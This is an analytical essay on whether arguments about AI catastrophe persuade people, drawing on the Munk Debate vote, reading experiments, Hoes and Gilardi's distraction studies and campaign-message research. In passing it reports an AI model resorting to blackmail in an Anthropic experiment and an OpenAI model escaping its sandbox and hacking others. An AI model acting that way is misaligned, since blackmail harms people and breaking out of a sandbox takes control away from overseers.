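Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard little, which is evidence against a single talk having a lasting effect. If hearing the case reliably and permanently added 12 points, the well-informed should have started higher. The effect may fade, or people may later come across good replies. The newcomers who chose to attend may also have been more anxious than most newcomers, which would hide a lasting effect.

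### The Munk Debate

At the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it does not. LeCun brought up the old fears about trains and the printing press. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a small swing of three points to LeCun and Mitchell, which made them the winners under the organisers' rules.

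Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first announced that support had fallen to 61%, and later corrected this to 64%.

Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If 500 had, the second figure would have a margin of error of about four points from chance alone, which is larger than the swing. People who answer an email about a debate may also differ from those who don't.

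A week after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) posted a summary of press coverage according to which "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. But 3 percent is the net change, which can be smaller than the share of people who changed their minds. If the same people voted both times, a fall from 67% to 64% could mean that 3% switched sides, or that 20% switched one way and 17% the other. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, but the totals can't show how many did.

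A yes-or-no vote also misses smaller changes. Someone who went from thinking the motion almost certainly true to probably true would have voted the same way twice, but the Harvard survey would have recorded a change.

The obvious difference between the two events is that Soares faced a moderator, while Bengio and Tegmark faced opponents. Kestin, the moderator, raised objections but was not trying to win. LeCun and Mitchell were trying to win, and they had as much time as the other side. This might explain why concern rose at one event and fell at the other, but the events also differed in date, audience and question. The effect of an opponent is therefore worth testing, though this comparison is poor evidence of its size.

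Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, suggests that LeCun benefited from seeming moderate beside Mitchell, who dismissed the idea of AI catastrophe entirely. He also thinks the claim that "people have always been afraid of technology" is easier to absorb in a short debate than an explanation of instrumental convergence. He admits that the first suggestion is a guess, and the second is also a guess.

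### Reading about catastrophe

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems because chance decides who gets which message. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see AI. They found little or no immediate effect. They also gave one group a packet about the dangers of AI, to check that their method could detect a change in opinion at all.

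Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 815 English speakers in the United States. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, passed a comprehension test and then answered more questions. Ninety-seven read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. The others read neutral explanations of language models or of the recommendation systems that shops and video sites use.

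Hou and colleagues analysed the changes within the Doomsday group. Those readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. For fear of losing control of AI, the result was inconclusive. The averages for the neutral groups, combined here in proportion to their size, make the picture clearer:

| Change on a five-point scale | Doomsday readers | Neutral readers | Difference |
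|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The last row shows why a comparison group matters. Agreement about losing control fell in every group, and it fell least among people who had read about the dangers. The statements in the second survey were more extreme than those in the first. People first had to say whether AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept, and later whether people might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Without the other groups for comparison, the Doomsday readers would seem to have become slightly less worried about losing control after reading about catastrophe.

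That comparison is tentative because Hou and colleagues did not test it. The difference also shrinks from 0.41 to about 0.21 if only the people who read about language models count as the neutral group. The Doomsday packet also covered more immediate problems, such as false information online, so some readers may have been reacting to those. People answered immediately after reading, when the text was still fresh.

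A change of half a point is still fairly large for one sitting. Field's reading experiment was too small to reliably detect a change of that size in AI researchers, so the half-point change doesn't prove that the public is easier to persuade. But it fits the Harvard pattern, in which newcomers changed their views most.

Advocates have also run smaller tests. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot with 100 people in which short explanations raised concern about AI risk and support for regulation. Its author wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, and a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

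### The distraction objection

If talk of catastrophe does change what people worry about, it might make them worry less about other problems, and many critics of AI companies think it does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Mitchell has made the same complaint, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of current systems, considers such talk a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI.

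The objection concerns present harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation and fake pornography. It could be right even if all four steps in the argument for catastrophe hold.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Talk of AI catastrophe attracts hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
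2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does now.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does now.

For each effect in premise 1, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of catastrophe caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems. For instance, investment in generative AI grew about eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and made more people worry about catastrophe. Executives dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy too, usually by playing risks down.

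On the claim about politicians, Swoboda and colleagues look at California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. This is a good counterexample to the idea that lawmakers care only about the distant future. But it covers only one state, and a critic could answer that the vetoed bill still took up months of attention.

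Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased or abusive material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about a misaligned superintelligence, so a team with a fixed budget would have to choose. But an independent inspector with access to a company's models could look for both kinds of problem. Whether the two causes compete therefore depends a good deal on the policy.

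### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The part of the objection about public opinion is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

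Participants in each main group saw five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. They also preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data.

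Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked what AI was likely to cause or be capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this could mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third used all three measures. Compared with the control group, people who saw the headlines about existential risk changed as follows:

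| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction objection were right, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative, but five of the six are positive. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Three effects remained clearly significant: both increases in the top row and the +0.18 below them.

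The exception is the −0.42 from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as a critic would expect. After adjustment, this result narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.051). But the third experiment, which had more participants, found a small change in the opposite direction. The simple average of the two results is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, while the average for likelihood is about +0.22. A small distraction effect on one measure is still possible, but a large general effect does not fit these results well.

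In the third experiment, every group, including those who had just read about existential threats, also rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm. The data support the cautious conclusion Hoes gives in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Safety advocates welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes had called the existential worry "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was not biased in favour of that worry. The post cites the finding as support for its view that people who start to worry about one danger from AI tend to worry more about the others.

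Critics would do better to accept Hoes and Gilardi's data and point out that their objection was mostly about newspaper space, research grants and parliamentary time. These are scarce, whereas anyone can rate both dangers nine out of ten. An experiment on readers can't show whether an editor who runs a story about extinction drops one about biased hiring software, or whether a minister who hosts a summit on catastrophic risk postpones a privacy bill. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi have therefore answered the objection as it applies to what individuals worry about, but not as it applies to institutions.

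### When campaigners choose the message

Some people who want action on catastrophic risk have decided that talking about catastrophe is a poor way to get action. To support this approach, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages about AI, drawn from a set of 18. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

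Arguments about jobs came first, arguments about children did nearly as well, and arguments about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

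The survey measured which messages people preferred, and in a forced choice some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. It had no control group and did not ask whether anyone's beliefs had changed. Its result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk raise concern about it, because a message can change what people believe without making them want to sign a petition.

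Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives similar advice, based on focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The company found a message most promising when it started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are useful for finding words that people understand, but these were not randomised, so they can't show how much the order matters.

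Campaigners who follow this advice will draw attention to present harms to build support for preventing future ones. Critics who fear distraction from these present harms may not be much happier with that, since campaigners who use job losses mainly to win support might lose interest in them once they get the law they wanted.

### Why persuasion is not proof

Like the researchers' reactions, these results can't show whether the argument for catastrophe is sound, because a confident speaker or an audience that visibly agrees can make a bad argument persuasive. Readers therefore can't judge Bengio and Tegmark's case by the swing against it, or Soares's by the rise at Harvard.

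Chatbot experiments show the problem especially clearly because the researchers chose beliefs whose truth they could judge independently. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was about as strong when the system just supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, which lowered belief by 11.6 points on average. Warning people that the system would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the system to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

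This is encouraging because it suggests that people respond to reasons and not just to fluency. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which similar conversations led people towards the false theories. Someone with an hour and no way to check what they hear may find selective evidence or false claims as convincing as good evidence.

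An argument's persuasiveness is weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose that, when equally well presented, a sound argument persuades 60% of newcomers and an unsound one persuades 50%. Learning that a newcomer was persuaded then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 60/50, or 1.2, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 55%. Counting more people from the same audience adds little, because they all heard the same speaker and could have been misled in the same way.

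People who watch the same debate can disagree about which arguments were good. Von Wendt thought the sceptics at the Munk Debate, LeCun and Mitchell, had "far weaker arguments". One of his readers thought they made the best arguments of the evening, but still moved towards Bengio's position because the sceptics had only made points the reader already knew and accepted.

### What a better study would include

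A stronger version of the Harvard study would recruit people before telling them the subject, then ask how much they already knew about it. The organisers would randomly assign them to hear the case for catastrophe, the case against, a debate between the two sides, or a talk on an unrelated subject. The last group would show how much people's answers change just from taking the same survey twice.

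The opposing speaker should be as skilled as the first, and ideally each side would have several speakers. With only one on each side, nobody could tell whether the argument or the speaker's delivery had changed people's views. Sceptics and safety researchers could each choose their own speakers and approve the survey questions in advance, and someone with no stake in the outcome could analyse the answers.

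Organisers could also include a well-delivered talk arguing for a claim they know is false, and tell the audience the truth afterwards. If that talk changed people's views as much as Soares did, the Harvard result would be very weak evidence about the merits of his case. If it changed them much less, that would be some reason to think listeners were responding to the quality of the argument.

Finally, the same people should answer again several months later, as Gates's interviewees did. The study would need a larger audience than a single lecture usually attracts. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 86 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the 6.4-point rise at Harvard. If half the effect had worn off by the follow-up, about 344 people in each group would need to answer again, and the study would have to start with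 more to allow for dropouts.
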